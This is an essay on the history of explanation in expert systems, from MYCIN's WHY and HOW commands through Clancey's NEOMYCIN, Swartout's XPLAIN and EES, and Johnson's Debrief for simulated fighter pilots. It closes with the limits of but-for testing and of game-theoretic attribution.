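When asked why it had not reached a conclusion, MYCIN found every rule that could have led to that conclusion and checked the history tree to see what had stopped each one. In one published exchange, only Rule 033 could have identified the organism as a streptococcus. The rule required a round organism, and MYCIN had already established that this one was a rod, so it never tried the rule.

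Another exchange concerns Rule 112, which MYCIN had avoided because it would have led to circular reasoning. The program offers to display the circle. To identify the organism, it had to find out about an earlier organism that might be the same. That depended on the organism's need for oxygen, which depended on its category, and Rule 112 could determine the category only from the identity. Few people could have reconstructed this circle from the advice alone, but the program could print it because it had recorded which goal led to which.

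Some questions assumed something false. If a doctor asked why MYCIN had not concluded that the organism was *E. coli* when it had, MYCIN ignored the wording and explained how it had reached that conclusion. When a user asked SHRDLU why it had dropped a block that it had never dropped, it replied "I can't explain a non-existent event".

### TEIRESIAS and the case for accuracy

Davis's work on explanation became part of his thesis program, TEIRESIAS. In *Interactive Transfer of Expertise*, Davis describes it as a program that helps an expert pass knowledge to a system like MYCIN. The expert knew medicine but not programming. In the example used throughout *Knowledge Acquisition I* (1980) and an earlier chapter on the program, the expert notices that MYCIN has identified the wrong organisms, uses the explanation commands to find the cause, and then corrects the knowledge.

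The earlier chapter, *Explanation* (1980), contains the fullest defence of reporting the record. It assumes that retracing a program's actions can explain them if the designer chooses the right level of detail. A chess program that reports that it "picked the best choice" explains almost nothing, and listing every movement of data inside the processor would be no better. The steps described must also account for everything the program does. In MYCIN, the right unit was the use of one rule. Medical experts had written the rules to express their own reasoning, so each rule was roughly one step of reasoning that a doctor would recognise.

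After choosing this unit, the designers changed MYCIN's code to record each attempt to apply a rule, used the tree of goals as the framework for understanding the record, and wrote a program to guide the user around it. The HOW command could also list rules that MYCIN had not yet tried. In one session, its reply lists a rule that MYCIN was using when it asked its question, one it had already used, and one it would try later.

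In the chapter, accuracy comes before everything else, including ease of understanding. The designers were tempted to "dress things up just a bit" and hide the less impressive parts of MYCIN's behaviour, but they resisted because the explanation facility was also a debugging tool. That use in debugging seems to me the best argument for the whole approach.

To find a faulty rule, an expert has to see the rule as it is, and an explanation reworded for easier reading would hide it.

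Accuracy sometimes made the answers harder to follow. The first eight or nine questions of a consultation came from MYCIN's start-up procedure, which worked differently from the rest of the program, although the questions looked the same on the screen. A doctor who typed WHY at that stage could be shown operations that made sense only to a programmer.

*Explanation* also concedes that the method does not suit every program. Repeating the arithmetic that a program used to analyse an electrical circuit would teach little physics. A program that diagnoses by combining probabilities is also hard to explain this way, at any level of detail, because doctors do not reason like that.

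### Five reasons to explain

A report of the record serves some of the five purposes that MYCIN's developers listed much better than others.

*Understanding* came first, because builders have to maintain the system's knowledge and users have to apply its advice. *Debugging* was the original purpose of RULE, and it remained important because people added the rules a few at a time. A plain record suits both purposes. It was less suitable for *education*, which the developers valued partly because users who learn something from a system are likely to come back to it. MYCIN's answers suited readers who already knew most of the rules and only needed a reminder. A student who did not know why a rule was true could not learn the reason from the answer. Clancey later analysed this weakness in detail.

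*Acceptance* meant convincing users and managers that the conclusions were reasonable. The developers expected that people who had followed the system's reasoning in several test cases and found it sensible would trust the system in new ones. *Persuasion* concerned the individual case. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* argues that because doctors are morally and legally responsible for treatment, they must understand a recommendation and must sometimes be persuaded of it. A later survey of physicians supported the developers' belief that doctors would want explanations. An accurate record can also dissuade a doctor by showing that the advice rests on a weak rule, which is useful for the patient.

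### What the builders found wanting

In 1979 and 1980 the group held a small series of seminars on questions that MYCIN had answered badly. One cause was that MYCIN did not keep track of the dialogue. Repeated WHYs worked because it recorded its place in the tree, but users had to restate the subject in every typed question and could not refer to earlier ones. SHRDLU, an older program, could work out what "that" meant when a user typed "why did you do that?" Winograd had set out to study language, while Shortliffe thought it unrealistic to tackle the problem thoroughly in one part of a dissertation and borrowed simpler methods.

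These methods contributed to the second problem, misread questions. MYCIN replaced the words of a question with standard synonyms from a dictionary of about 1,400 words, compared the result with about 50 patterns, and used a scoring system to guess which medical facts the doctor meant. This worked fairly well because specialists in infectious disease use a narrow vocabulary, but it took little account of what the doctor wanted to know. MYCIN treated a question as about the current case only if it contained a label such as ORGANISM-1. A doctor who asked why it was asking whether "the patient" had a fever of unknown origin therefore received a rule about heart infections that used this fact. The answer correctly described MYCIN's knowledge but did not tell the doctor whether the fever mattered in the current case.

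The third limit lay in the *rule interpreter*, the code that decided which rules to try and when. MYCIN could take its rules apart because they had templates, but Scott and colleagues did not try to make it read the interpreter. Instead, they wrote their own understanding of the interpreter into "specialists", pieces of code that each answered one type of question. When MYCIN explained that it had skipped the streptococcus rule because one condition was already false, it took that condition from its data, but a programmer had supplied the principle that a false condition makes MYCIN skip a rule.

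This weakens the claim that the explanations were bound to be accurate. Davis and colleagues list the skipping of such rules among three recent additions to MYCIN's search procedure. After such a change, somebody had to make sure that the specialists still described the interpreter correctly. A specialist that nobody had updated could have kept giving clear answers about a procedure that MYCIN no longer followed.

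One partial remedy was to move decisions out of the interpreter and into *meta-rules*, which are rules about which other rules to use. For example, to make consultations easier for the user, MYCIN's designers wanted it to ask first about cultures that had grown bacteria. They had originally built this choice into the order of a list in the system's code. A meta-rule could state the policy explicitly, which made it easy to explain and change.

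Other decisions were hidden inside the medical rules. According to *Explanation*, some rule writers had ordered the conditions so that MYCIN would investigate one fact before another. The system did not mark these rules, so a doctor who read one in good English could not tell that the order of its conditions was deliberate.

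## The view that a justification needs knowledge the running program lacks

MYCIN could keep a perfect record of its reasoning and print it in clear English without showing a doctor why its advice was good. William Clancey encountered this problem soon after he joined the project in January 1975. One rule forbade giving the antibiotic tetracycline to young children. Clancey (1993), in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, recalls that he knew what all the words meant but could not see why the rule was correct. In April 1975 he wrote an essay about why it was so hard to understand. He later developed the question into a chapter of his dissertation and then a long journal article.

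### The tetracycline rule

Clancey, in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of that article from 1983, gives the rule as "If the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline". He then fills in the steps between the two halves:

- A young child takes tetracycline.
- The drug settles in the growing bones, a process known as chelation.
- The child's permanent teeth turn black.
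- This is an undesirable change to the body, so the doctor should not give the drug.

MYCIN contained only the first and last steps of this chain. A doctor could use its WHY command to see which rule had led to a question and which goal the rule served, but not the steps that connected the rule's condition to its conclusion. Leaving those steps out did not make the program's advice worse. Chelation works the same way in every child, so reasoning through it in each consultation would only have produced the same advice more slowly.

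The missing steps matter when somebody ought to break the rule. If a child has an infection that could be fatal, curing it matters more than avoiding stained teeth, so a doctor who knows that the rule is about teeth can prescribe the drug anyway. Without that explanation, the doctor cannot tell whether the rule is meant to prevent stained teeth or death.

It is not obvious how many steps a justification needs. One could ask which ions take part in chelation, and the explanation would soon be about chemical bonds. Most people are happy to stop once they learn that the drug can blacken teeth. Clancey suggested that an explanation satisfies people once it reaches a pattern they already know. Most rules against particular antibiotics are based on an unwanted effect on the body, such as nausea, diarrhoea or black teeth, and people already understand why a patient would want to avoid these.

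### What GUIDON could not teach

Clancey built GUIDON, a tutoring program, to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules. The rules came from experts, so in theory students would be able to learn from them, and MYCIN's explanation facility was supposed to do much of the teaching. Clancey (1981), in *The Epistemology of A Rule-Based Expert System*, an early version of the article, calls it "completely surprising" how little the facility could do for a student.He sorted what was missing into three kinds of knowledge, using a rule about steroids as his main example. Under Rule 543, if a patient with bacterial meningitis is taking steroids and there is only circumstantial evidence about the organism, MYCIN should suspect *E. coli* (0.4), *Klebsiella* (0.2) or *Pseudomonas* (0.1). To explain this rule properly, a teacher would need:

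- *Support knowledge*, which is the reason the rule holds. Steroids weaken the immune response, so bacteria that normally live harmlessly in the body can cause an infection.
- *Structural knowledge*, which is the classification that the rule fits into. Taking steroids is one of several things that can make a patient a "compromised host", someone with weak defences, and the three organisms all belong to a group that is an unusual cause of bacterial meningitis. MYCIN had so little of this knowledge that none of its rules even stated that *E. coli* is a bacterium.
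- *Strategic knowledge*, which is the plan for deciding what to consider and when. A doctor might, for example, look for anything about the patient that widens the list of suspects.

The rule writers had hidden some strategy in the order of conditions, but often there was no other strategy to find. MYCIN asked about alcoholism before steroids because it tried the rules for each goal in numerical order, and somebody had entered Rule 535, about alcoholics, before Rule 543, about steroids. The order had no medical reason, though a student who asked about it would expect one.

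The record of the program's reasoning could even reverse medical cause and effect. In one session MYCIN asks whether the patient is a compromised host, and the user types WHY three times. In substance, MYCIN answers that if the patient is not a compromised host, he is not immunosuppressed; that if he is not immunosuppressed, he has not received steroids; and that steroids bear on which organism is causing the meningitis. Each step is a sensible way to avoid an unnecessary question. But steroids suppress the immune system, so a student who read the answers as an account of causes would get them backwards.

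Clancey wrote a small program to show what support knowledge could add. It restated the facts in MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis as steps in a standard story of infection: an organism enters the body, travels to the site, multiplies and causes symptoms. For the rule connecting alcoholism with one kind of meningitis, the program explained that alcoholics can breathe secretions from the mouth and throat into their lungs, which lets organisms in, and that their resistance is low. The reader still had to know that the organism causing this meningitis normally lives in the mouth and throat and could travel from the lungs in the blood.

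Clancey considered putting these causal steps into the rules and having MYCIN reason with them, but decided that this would often not work. A doctor usually cannot observe how an organism got to the brain, and works out the route only after deciding which organism it is. Experts reach a diagnosis through loose associations between symptoms and diseases, and use the causal explanation to check the result or to make sense of something odd. The knowledge that justifies a diagnosis is therefore often a poor guide to reaching one, which is a good reason to leave it out of the running program.

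### NEOMYCIN

Clancey rebuilt MYCIN's rules as a new system, NEOMYCIN, to supply the missing strategy and structure. MYCIN's meta-rules were too specific for anyone to learn much from them. One of them, for patients with a pelvic abscess, put rules mentioning one family of bacteria ahead of rules mentioning another. It did not include the principle behind this order, which was to consider common causes first.

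NEOMYCIN's meta-rules did not name particular diseases. One was "If there are unusual causes, then pursue them." When the current hypothesis was bacterial meningitis, the program looked up "unusual causes" in its classification, found three groups of organisms, and investigated each in turn. While doing so, it asked whether the patient was a compromised host before asking about a low white-cell count, because doctors tend to ask the more general question first. A student could learn the plan from the meta-rule and the medicine from the classification, then use the same plan on another disease.

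The conversion took many hours of consultation with the people who had written MYCIN's rules, because only they could say why a given condition was there. For instance, the rule about alcoholics included a condition that the patient be over 17. This encoded the assumption that children are not alcoholics, but it looked exactly like the conditions that concerned meningitis.

### XPLAIN and the question about calcium

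At MIT, William Swartout found the same gap in the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, a program made of procedures instead of rules. It recommended doses of digitalis, a drug that strengthens and steadies the heartbeat but is poisonous at doses only slightly above the effective one. Gorry, whose essay had encouraged MYCIN's builders, helped write the program.

In the spring of 1979 Swartout asked medical students and fellows to run the program and ask aloud any questions they had, which he answered himself. One asked about a recommendation, "Why do we want to make a temporary reduction?" Swartout explained that the patient was about to have surgery, which can make people more sensitive to digitalis. The program could not have given that reason. When a user typed "why?" in response to a question about the level of calcium in the blood, the program gave its top goal, which was to begin therapy, and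 the steps it was carrying out, which were to check sensitivities and, as part of that, to check sensitivity due to calcium. The reply was true, but it would not have helped a doctor who did not know what calcium had to do with digitalis.

The programmer knew the reason for the calcium check, but the program worked without it. Swartout (1983), in *XPLAIN*, compares this to baking a cake from a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for. Attaching an English sentence to the check, which Swartout calls "canned text", is an easy way to supply the reason, but the explanation becomes wrong if a programmer changes the check and forgets to update the sentence. Swartout therefore built XPLAIN, in which a program called the "writer" produces the adviser and records how it did so.

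The writer drew on two collections of knowledge. The *domain model* held facts about the heart, of the sort medical students learn in lectures:

- High calcium in the blood increases automaticity, the tendency of other parts of the heart to take over from its natural pacemaker.
- Low potassium also increases automaticity.
- So does digitalis.
- Increased automaticity can lead to ventricular fibrillation, a dangerous disturbance of the heartbeat.

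The *domain principles* specified what to do, which these facts do not, and they resemble what students learn later on the wards. Swartout's example is the common-sense principle that a patient should get less of a drug if something about the patient makes its harmful effects worse. In XPLAIN this principle had three parts. The goal was to anticipate a drug's toxicity. The "domain rationale" was a pattern to look for in the model, a finding that causes some dangerous change which more of the drug would also cause. The "prototype method" was to reduce the dose if the patient had the finding and otherwise to leave it unchanged.

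The writer began with the goal of administering digitalis and split it into smaller goals, one of which was to anticipate toxicity. The principle applied to this goal, so the writer searched the model for its pattern. High calcium and low potassium both matched, because each can lead to ventricular fibrillation, as can digitalis. The writer then made a copy of the method for each, with "high calcium" or "low potassium" in place of "the finding". This created new goals, such as determining whether the patient's calcium was high and reducing the dose. The writer kept splitting these until it reached built-in operations, such as addition.

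The two copies of the method did not determine whether one reduction was enough for a patient with both conditions, and the writer made resolving this a further goal. For digitalis the right answer was to make both reductions, so the writer joined the two pieces of code, with the second starting from the result of the first.

The writer recorded all these decisions in a tree called the *refinement structure*. It ran once, before any doctor used the adviser, and the finished adviser ran without using the facts about automaticity. When a doctor typed "why?", a separate part of XPLAIN found the current step in the tree and traced it back to the decisions behind it.

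In the published session, the adviser first asks about potassium. When the user asks why, it replies that it is anticipating digitalis toxicity, which is the goal above the question in the tree. It then explains that low potassium increases automaticity, which may cause ventricular fibrillation, and that digitalis also increases automaticity. This explanation fills in the principle's pattern with facts from the model. The last sentence of the answer is the filled-in method, which is to reduce the dose if the adviser finds low potassium. When the user asks why about calcium, the answer is shorter because XPLAIN has a record of what it has already explained. It states only that high calcium "also" increases automaticity and that it will reduce the dose "as with decreased serum-k" (potassium).

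Swartout attributes the improvement mainly to the refinement structure, because the code that produced the English was not very different from the old adviser's. The old program had multiplied the dose by 0.75 when calcium was high, and the new answers in the published exchange still don't explain the size of a reduction.

Having to state what each condition causes may also have helped the builders notice mistakes. The old adviser counted thyroid function and advanced age among its "sensitivities". Swartout notes that he and his colleagues no longer thought this right, because these conditions tend to slow the kidneys' removal of the drug and do not make the heart more sensitive to it. A program that only described its own code would have kept listing them as sensitivities.

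### Explainable Expert Systems

At the Information Sciences Institute, Swartout, Neches and Moore turned the idea into a general framework for building expert systems. Neches and colleagues wanted to record the knowledge behind a design both to explain the system and to make it easier to maintain. DARPA funded the work through NASA's Ames Research Center, about three decades before launching its programme on explainable AI. *Explanations in knowledge systems* (Swartout, Paris and Moore, 1991) places the project within DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative.

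XPLAIN had avoided the problem of choosing between several ways to do the same thing. Explainable Expert Systems (EES) added *trade-offs*, which describe the good and bad effects of choosing a method, and *preferences*, which rank those effects. It also represented *terminology* separately. An EES system stored definitions of its terms, used them in its reasoning and could show them to the user. XPLAIN had no way to deal with confusion about terms, such as that of a user in the 1979 trials who was unsure whether "stable" kidney function could mean stable but abnormal.

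The main demonstration was the Program Enhancement Advisor, which suggested improvements to programs in the language Lisp. For example, it suggested replacing the command `setq` with `setf`. `setq` can give a value only to a variable with a simple name, while `setf` can also give one to other storage locations, such as one half of a pair. An ordinary expert system would have had a rule for this replacement. Paris describes how the EES program writer derived the suggestion instead.

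The user wants a program that is easier to maintain, so the writer starts with the goal of applying "transformations that enhance maintainability". No stored plan fits this goal, so the writer looks for an equivalent. It splits the goal in two, using the fact that every transformation is either local or distributed. A transformation is local if one expression is enough to tell whether it applies. The writer still has no plan for the local transformations, so it uses the definition of a maintainability-enhancing transformation, which is one that replaces a construct with another of more general use. Finally, it lists the local transformations that fit this definition. One of them replaces `setq` with `setf`, and the writer has a plan for applying it.

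The writer recorded each of these moves. A user who asked why she should make the change learned that it enhances maintainability. If she asked why again, she learned that such transformations replace a construct with a more general one, and then what `setf` and `setq` can each do. Interpreting the second "why?" correctly also depended on Moore's work on dialogue.

### How closely the explanation has to match

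Paris claims that EES's explanations are "always guaranteed to be accurate" and reflect any change to the system, because EES generates them from the same knowledge bases as the program. The Full Spectrum Command team later hoped to get the same benefit from an automated planner.

The claim holds up well for the facts that the writer has to use. If somebody deletes the statement that high calcium increases automaticity and runs the writer again, calcium no longer matches the pattern, and the new adviser neither asks about it nor explains it. Deleting an explanatory sentence that was only attached to the code would leave the code unchanged.

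The guarantee is weaker in the middle of a causal chain. XPLAIN's principle matched a finding and a drug that lead to the same danger. If the builder had put the wrong mechanism between calcium and fibrillation, the principle would apparently still have matched, and the writer would have produced the same correct program with a false explanation. Medicine has real cases of this. Students used to learn that low glucose in the spinal fluid points to bacterial meningitis because "bacteria eat glucose". Clancey reports that research has discredited the explanation, although the sign is still useful. If XPLAIN's domain model had contained that explanation, the system could have given good advice and justified it with false biology.

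If a wrong fact affects the program, the advice and the explanation will both be wrong, and their agreement will make the error more convincing to anyone who cannot check it. An expert who can check it is better off, because the false statement is on the screen. Similarly, Paris concedes that some programmers will not think `setf` is easier to maintain, but they can see from the rationale what they disagree with.

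The match between explanation and program also depends on everyone making changes in the knowledge bases and rerunning the writer. Editing the finished program by hand brings back the problem of canned text, which can stop matching the code. Unlike MYCIN, XPLAIN deliberately hid from doctors any steps of a method that the builder had marked as bookkeeping. This made the answers much easier to read, but a bug in the bookkeeping would not have appeared in them.

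### The cost of writing everything down first

For the Program Enhancement Advisor to derive one suggestion about `setf`, its builders had to define a program, a transformation, a storage location, a simple variable, a generalised variable and the difference between local and distributed changes. They also had to write the plans that used these definitions. One fact they entered was that changing `setq` to `setf` makes a program easier to maintain. The system's first answer to "why?" repeated this fact, and only its second answer gave a reason.

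Paris calls capturing the complete rationale for a system "a daunting task", and the EES project aimed to capture only the parts that mattered most for explanation. The project produced several "demonstration-size" systems: the Lisp adviser, a prototype for finding faults in computer networks, and another for cardiologists in intensive care. XPLAIN had rewritten major portions of the digitalis program, which was also small compared with a working hospital system.

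Swartout had expected automatic programming to be too hard and at first planned to write the refinement structures by hand. He changed his mind during the project, finding that once the knowledge was represented well enough to produce explanations, getting a program to write the adviser from it was not much harder. He suspected that this was true in general but left the question open. Even if he was right, somebody still has to do the hard work of representing the knowledge that way. Clancey had the same worry about his own framework, which could turn an expert into "a taxonomist of his or her own knowledge".

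The builders expected the initial work to save some effort later, because most of the principles for anticipating sensitivity to digitalis would apply to any drug, and an adviser for another drug would mainly need new facts. The demonstration systems were too small to show whether this would save as much work as the initial effort required.

### Clancey's second thoughts

Swartout's account assumes that somebody had the reason in mind when writing the program. This is plausible for a programmer who adds a check after reading that calcium makes digitalis more dangerous, but Clancey had already noticed that it was often untrue of MYCIN's experts. When he asked doctors to justify rules they believed and followed, many could not, or came up with a justification so slowly and tentatively that it was clearly not how they normally reasoned. In such cases the reason had played no part in writing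 the rule, so anyone who added one later would be supplying a new argument for it.

Clancey and his colleagues had treated support knowledge as objective documentation of why a rule was correct. Ten years after the article, he preferred to call it a *design rationale*, an account of why people had built the model in a certain way. Any number of such accounts can be given for or against a rule, and their force depends on the circumstances in which people use the rule. He thought a good one should describe what had gone wrong with the previous version in practice. For the tetracycline rule, it would record who had objected to an earlier rule and after which cases, as well as the chemistry of growing bones.

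He also doubted some of what he had written about making knowledge explicit. MYCIN's builders could replace the age condition in the alcoholism rule with a separate statement that children are probably not alcoholics. But MYCIN did not understand what alcoholism was, so it is hard to see how this would make the meaning any more explicit. In 1975 he had labelled his printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows". By 1993 he thought a better label would have been "Our representations of what Drs. Shortliffe, Blum, and Yu know."

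Clancey kept the framework of strategy, structure and support, which he thought had held up, but he regretted treating the program as an authority that passed knowledge down to students. He wrote that if he could start again, he would give MYCIN to medical students along with some cases it handled well, then challenge them to find patients in the clinic whose cases it could not handle and to explain why it failed.

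## The view that reasons must be found by testing the agent

After a mission, fighter pilots describe what happened and explain their main decisions in a debriefing. Debrief, a system Johnson published in 1994, did this for a simulated pilot. It put the pilot's decision procedure back into the situation in which it had made a choice, removed one fact at a time, and noted which removals changed the choice, so it did not need a full list of the rules the pilot had applied, and nobody had to write down the reasons behind those rules.

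TacAir-Soar was a program that piloted aircraft in a battlefield simulator. The armed forces expected to use such simulations for training and for evaluating missions, tactics and new weapons, so the simulated pilots had to behave like human ones. Watching them fly was a poor way to check this, because a pilot's behaviour depends on how it assesses the situation and on goals that change from moment to moment.

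### The case against records and built-in reasons

Johnson thought that reports of which rules had fired tended to fail as explanations because they contained too much detail about how the programmers had built the system, and too little about the subject or the reasons for the design. MYCIN had partly avoided the first problem because its rules followed doctors' reasoning. TacAir-Soar used rules for everything, including internal steps such as setting up its own representation of a problem. More than 6,000 rules fired in a typical run, and many of them would have meant nothing to a naval officer.

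NEOMYCIN and Explainable Expert Systems had dealt with this by having their builders state strategies and subject knowledge explicitly. Johnson objected to this approach on practical grounds. Nobody yet knew the best strategies for a simulated pilot or the best way to represent its knowledge. The pilot also had to perceive, react, plan, work out what its opponents were planning and reason about geometry, all under severe time limits. Building an agent that did all of this at once was hard enough without also requiring it to fit a design chosen for explanation.

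### What Debrief used from Soar

Soar, the framework that ran both programs, is also a theory of how people think. A Soar agent represents its situation as a *state*, a set of named facts with values. Some values are objects with facts of their own. For example, a "bogey", or unknown aircraft, has an intention, which may be "known hostile". The agent acts by choosing *operators*, such as Employ-Weapons.

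When Soar's rules cannot settle what to do next, it treats this as a separate problem and stores the solution as a new rule, called a *chunk*. The chunk's conditions are the facts from the original situation that the solution depended on, so if those facts hold again, the chunk supplies the result immediately. Soar does not let an agent read its own rules, including chunks. Its designers chose this limit because people also find it hard to inspect their own memories.

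While the pilot flew, each time it applied an operator that the developers had marked as explainable, Debrief saved an event and any facts that had changed since the previous one. The developers also had to specify which facts were relevant to explanation and how they could change, but they did not have to specify how the pilot used those facts in its decisions. Full Spectrum Command later adopted Debrief's logging, but not its replaying of decisions.

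### Why the pilot used its weapons

In Johnson's example, a fighter is patrolling when an unknown aircraft appears on its radar. An E2C, a plane that scans the airspace for the fighters, confirms that the aircraft is hostile. The fighter closes in, destroys it with a missile and goes back to its patrol. Afterwards the user asks for a summary of the mission, picks out the statement "I started using my weapons", and asks for the reason. Debrief then works through four steps:

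1. *Recall the situation.* Debrief rebuilds the state at the moment of the decision. The pilot had decided to intercept the bogey and had just chosen a path.
2. *Confirm the decision.* It copies this state, disconnects the decision procedure from the simulator so that nothing can affect the battle, and runs it. The pilot chooses Employ-Weapons again.
3. *Remove one fact and rerun.* If the pilot now chooses a different action, the missing fact mattered, and Debrief keeps it as a reason.
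4. *Look inside complex facts.* If a fact that mattered is an object, Debrief removes the object's properties in the same way.

The second step is necessary because Debrief saves the state only after the pilot has chosen an operator, and by then the operator may have altered the state. If the decision does not recur, Debrief also recalls the previous state and looks for a mixture of the two that reproduces the decision.

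Explaining the use of weapons took one rerun to confirm the decision and seven with altered states. Showing that the bogey mattered took two of the seven, presumably because the state referred to it twice, as the bogey and as the main threat. The other five showed which of its properties mattered.

A state contains many more facts than that, but chunks kept the number of reruns small. The confirming run produced a chunk whose conditions were that the bogey was the main threat, it was known to be hostile, the pilot had contact with it, the rules of engagement allowed an attack, and the pilot had chosen its path. These conditions were more or less the answer the user wanted, but Debrief could not read them and could only observe whether the chunk still fired. If Debrief removed the pilot's own altitude, the chunk would still match, and Soar would return Employ-Weapons without a rerun. Soar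 would have to simulate the decision only when the chunk no longer matched, for example after Debrief removed the bogey's hostile intention. Nearly every rerun therefore identified a fact that had mattered to the pilot's decision.

When Debrief removed a fact from the pilot agent, the agent often deduced it again. Debrief had to detect this, because otherwise a fact that mattered could have looked irrelevant. Other removals left the agent stuck, and Debrief had to distinguish this from the ordinary pauses in which Soar turns to a smaller problem.

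The finished answer gave the reasons and added that, in slightly different circumstances, the pilot might have flown towards the bogey to reduce the distance. Finding this alternative took almost no extra work, because any rerun that changed the choice also showed what the pilot would have chosen instead.

Debrief reran the pilot's own decision procedure, so its answers were probably faithful. They left out implementation detail, but they also lacked justification in Swartout's sense, even though Johnson had criticised rule records for lacking the reasons behind a design. A user could learn that the pilot attacked because the rules of engagement allowed it, but not why a pilot should wait for the rules to allow an attack.

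### Later questions and questions about beliefs

When Debrief finished an analysis, it stored the facts that had mattered as one chunk. It stored each alternative action, with the situation that would have led to it, as a separate chunk. If the pilot used its weapons again for the same reasons, Debrief could take the explanation from these chunks, and had to rerun the decision only where the situation differed. A typical session added between 500 and 1,000 chunks. Johnson reports that they sped up explanation within a single mission, but leaves the question of how much they helped from one mission to the next to future experiments. As with canned text, the stored explanations could become wrong when the program changed. If the developers revised the pilot's rules but kept the old chunks, Debrief could explain the pilot's actions with reasons based on the old rules.

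The explanation of an action listed the pilot's conclusions about the situation, which could be wrong. If the E2C had misidentified an airliner, "the bogey was hostile" would accurately report a false belief. The user could therefore also ask why the pilot held a belief.

To explain a belief, Debrief found the moment it first appeared and the operator that the pilot was applying at the time. It then tried to rerun that operator. If the operator ran only after Debrief had removed the belief from the state, the operator must have produced the belief, since the pilot had no need to establish something it already accepted. In other cases, Debrief removed the belief and reran the operator, and if the belief came back, the operator was probably responsible. Debrief could then look for the facts behind the operator, as it did for actions. For example, the pilot believed that the rules of engagement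 allowed an attack because the bogey was known to be hostile, electronic equipment had identified it, and the E2C had confirmed the identification.

### The trials with reserve pilots

Debrief had over 1,700 production rules and could describe or explain 66 types of event, using a vocabulary of 259 words and phrases. It covered fights between one aircraft and one or two opponents.

Fighter pilots from the US Naval Reserve tried Debrief in formative evaluations, which are trials run during a system's development to find out what to change. The pilots kept wanting to question statements that Debrief made during an explanation, which led to the facility for explaining beliefs. Johnson considered Debrief's English its weakest point, but the pilots did not much mind, because they were mainly interested in how TacAir-Soar reasoned.

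Johnson also concluded that the explanations were "extremely helpful" for checking the agent's performance and building confidence in it. The paper does not report the number of pilots, a comparison with a group that had no explanations, or any measure of whether the pilots found more faults. Trials of this kind can show what experts ask about and whether they would like to have the tool, but not whether the pilots' greater confidence was deserved, because a program that gave plausible but false reasons might have built confidence just as well. A better test would have been to plant mistakes in TacAir-Soar's rules and count how many the pilots caught with and without Debrief.

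### Reasons that consist in an absence

Debrief finds reasons by removing facts from the state, so it can miss a reason that depends on something being absent. For example, a pilot might fire only when there is no friendly aircraft near the target, and an officer checking its judgement would want to know that this condition played a part. The state may contain no fact recording that absence, which would leave Debrief nothing to remove. It would have to add a friendly aircraft and see whether the pilot held its fire, but its algorithm does not add facts.

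Johnson acknowledges that Debrief may miss such reasons, and attributes the problem to Soar, which cannot always trace a decision back through a condition that requires something to be absent. Developers of Soar systems worked around this by recording absences explicitly, for instance by giving a fact the value "unknown". If the state contained the entry "friendly aircraft near target: none", Debrief could remove it like any other fact. But someone has to think of each such entry beforehand, and there is no limit to the things that could be absent. The method was meant to save developers from having to anticipate the pilot's reasons, but it only partly does so for absences.

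### When either of two facts would have been enough

The algorithm has another weakness, which Johnson does not discuss. Suppose the pilot turns for home if it is low on fuel or has no missiles left, and on one mission both are true. The table shows what this pilot would do in each rerun, compared with a pilot that turns back only when both are true.

| Facts left in the state | Either fact is enough | Both facts are needed |
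|---|---|---|
| Low fuel, missiles gone | Turns for home | Turns for home |
| Missiles gone | Turns for home | Carries on |
| Low fuel | Turns for home | Carries on |
| Neither | Carries on | Carries on |

Debrief would produce the first three rows. Removing either fact changes the stubborn pilot's choice, so Debrief correctly keeps both. The ordinary pilot makes the same choice when either fact is removed alone, so Debrief discards both. If nothing else influenced the decision, Debrief would have no reason left for a sensible turn. The mistake is visible only in the last row, which Debrief never tests.

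The chunks would not help, because Debrief could use these rules but could not read them. The confirming run would build a chunk from whichever fact Soar had used, say low fuel, so the chunk would contain the correct reason. But removing that fact would stop the chunk from firing and force a rerun, which would reach the same decision because of the missing missiles.

If the two facts were both properties of the bogey, removing the whole bogey would change the choice, but removing either property alone would not. Debrief would then report that the bogey mattered but identify no property of it that did, which would warn the user that something was missing from the explanation.

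Lawyers know Debrief's procedure as the "but-for" test, under which one thing caused another if the second would not have happened but for the first. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) discusses a forest fire in which an arsonist drops a match and lightning strikes, when either would have been enough to burn the forest down. Under the but-for test, neither is a cause, because the forest would have burned without it. On Halpern's definition, the match and the lightning together are the cause, and each is part of it. Two earlier versions of the definition counted each as a separate cause, because they allowed one to suppose that the other had not happened. The choice between these answers hardly matters for a debriefing, since the pilot only needs to report that it was low on fuel and out of missiles, and that either would have made it return home.

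Removing facts in pairs would solve this example but not one with three facts that are each sufficient, and removing every possible combination soon takes too much computation. Twenty facts have more than a million combinations. Early methods for explaining learned classifiers had the same problem. *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) showed this with the expression "1 OR 1". Hiding either 1 leaves the answer certain to be 1, so a method that hides one value at a time treats both as irrelevant.

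Their remedy is to reveal the facts one by one, in every possible order, and average how much each changes the expected result. If low fuel and missing missiles are each as likely to be true as false, the ordinary pilot turns for home in three of the four possible cases, so the starting expectation is 3/4. Whichever fact comes first raises it to 1, a gain of 1/4, and the other adds nothing, so each fact averages 1/8 over the two orders. For the stubborn pilot, the expectation goes from 1/4 to 1/2 and then to 1, which gives each fact an average of 3/8. Both facts now get credit in both cases, but someone who sees only two equal scores may not realise that the stubborn pilot needed both facts and the ordinary pilot needed only one. Because the number of orders grows rapidly with the number of facts, Štrumbelj and Kononenko estimate the averages from a sample.

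Redundancy also hampers comparable experiments inside neural networks. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that disabling three main components of a small language model cut its margin in favour of the right answer, initially 2.57, by only 0.28 because backups took over. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* that standard methods often detect only part of such either-or arrangements.

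Even a complete set of reruns can leave out something the user wants to know. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) describes an imaginary bank that checks the credit scores of men and rejects everybody else outright. The bank rejects Alice, who has bad credit. If she had been a man, it would have checked her score and rejected her anyway. A better score alone would not have helped, because the bank would not have looked at it. The but-for test therefore finds no cause, even though the bank rejected her for her sex. To identify her sex as the cause, one has to imagine her as a man while holding fixed the fact that she never failed a credit check.

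Finding the right facts to hold fixed can again require searching exponentially many combinations. Urbaniak and colleagues instead sample the combinations and give each candidate cause a graded score, but sampling may miss an important combination that rarely comes up.

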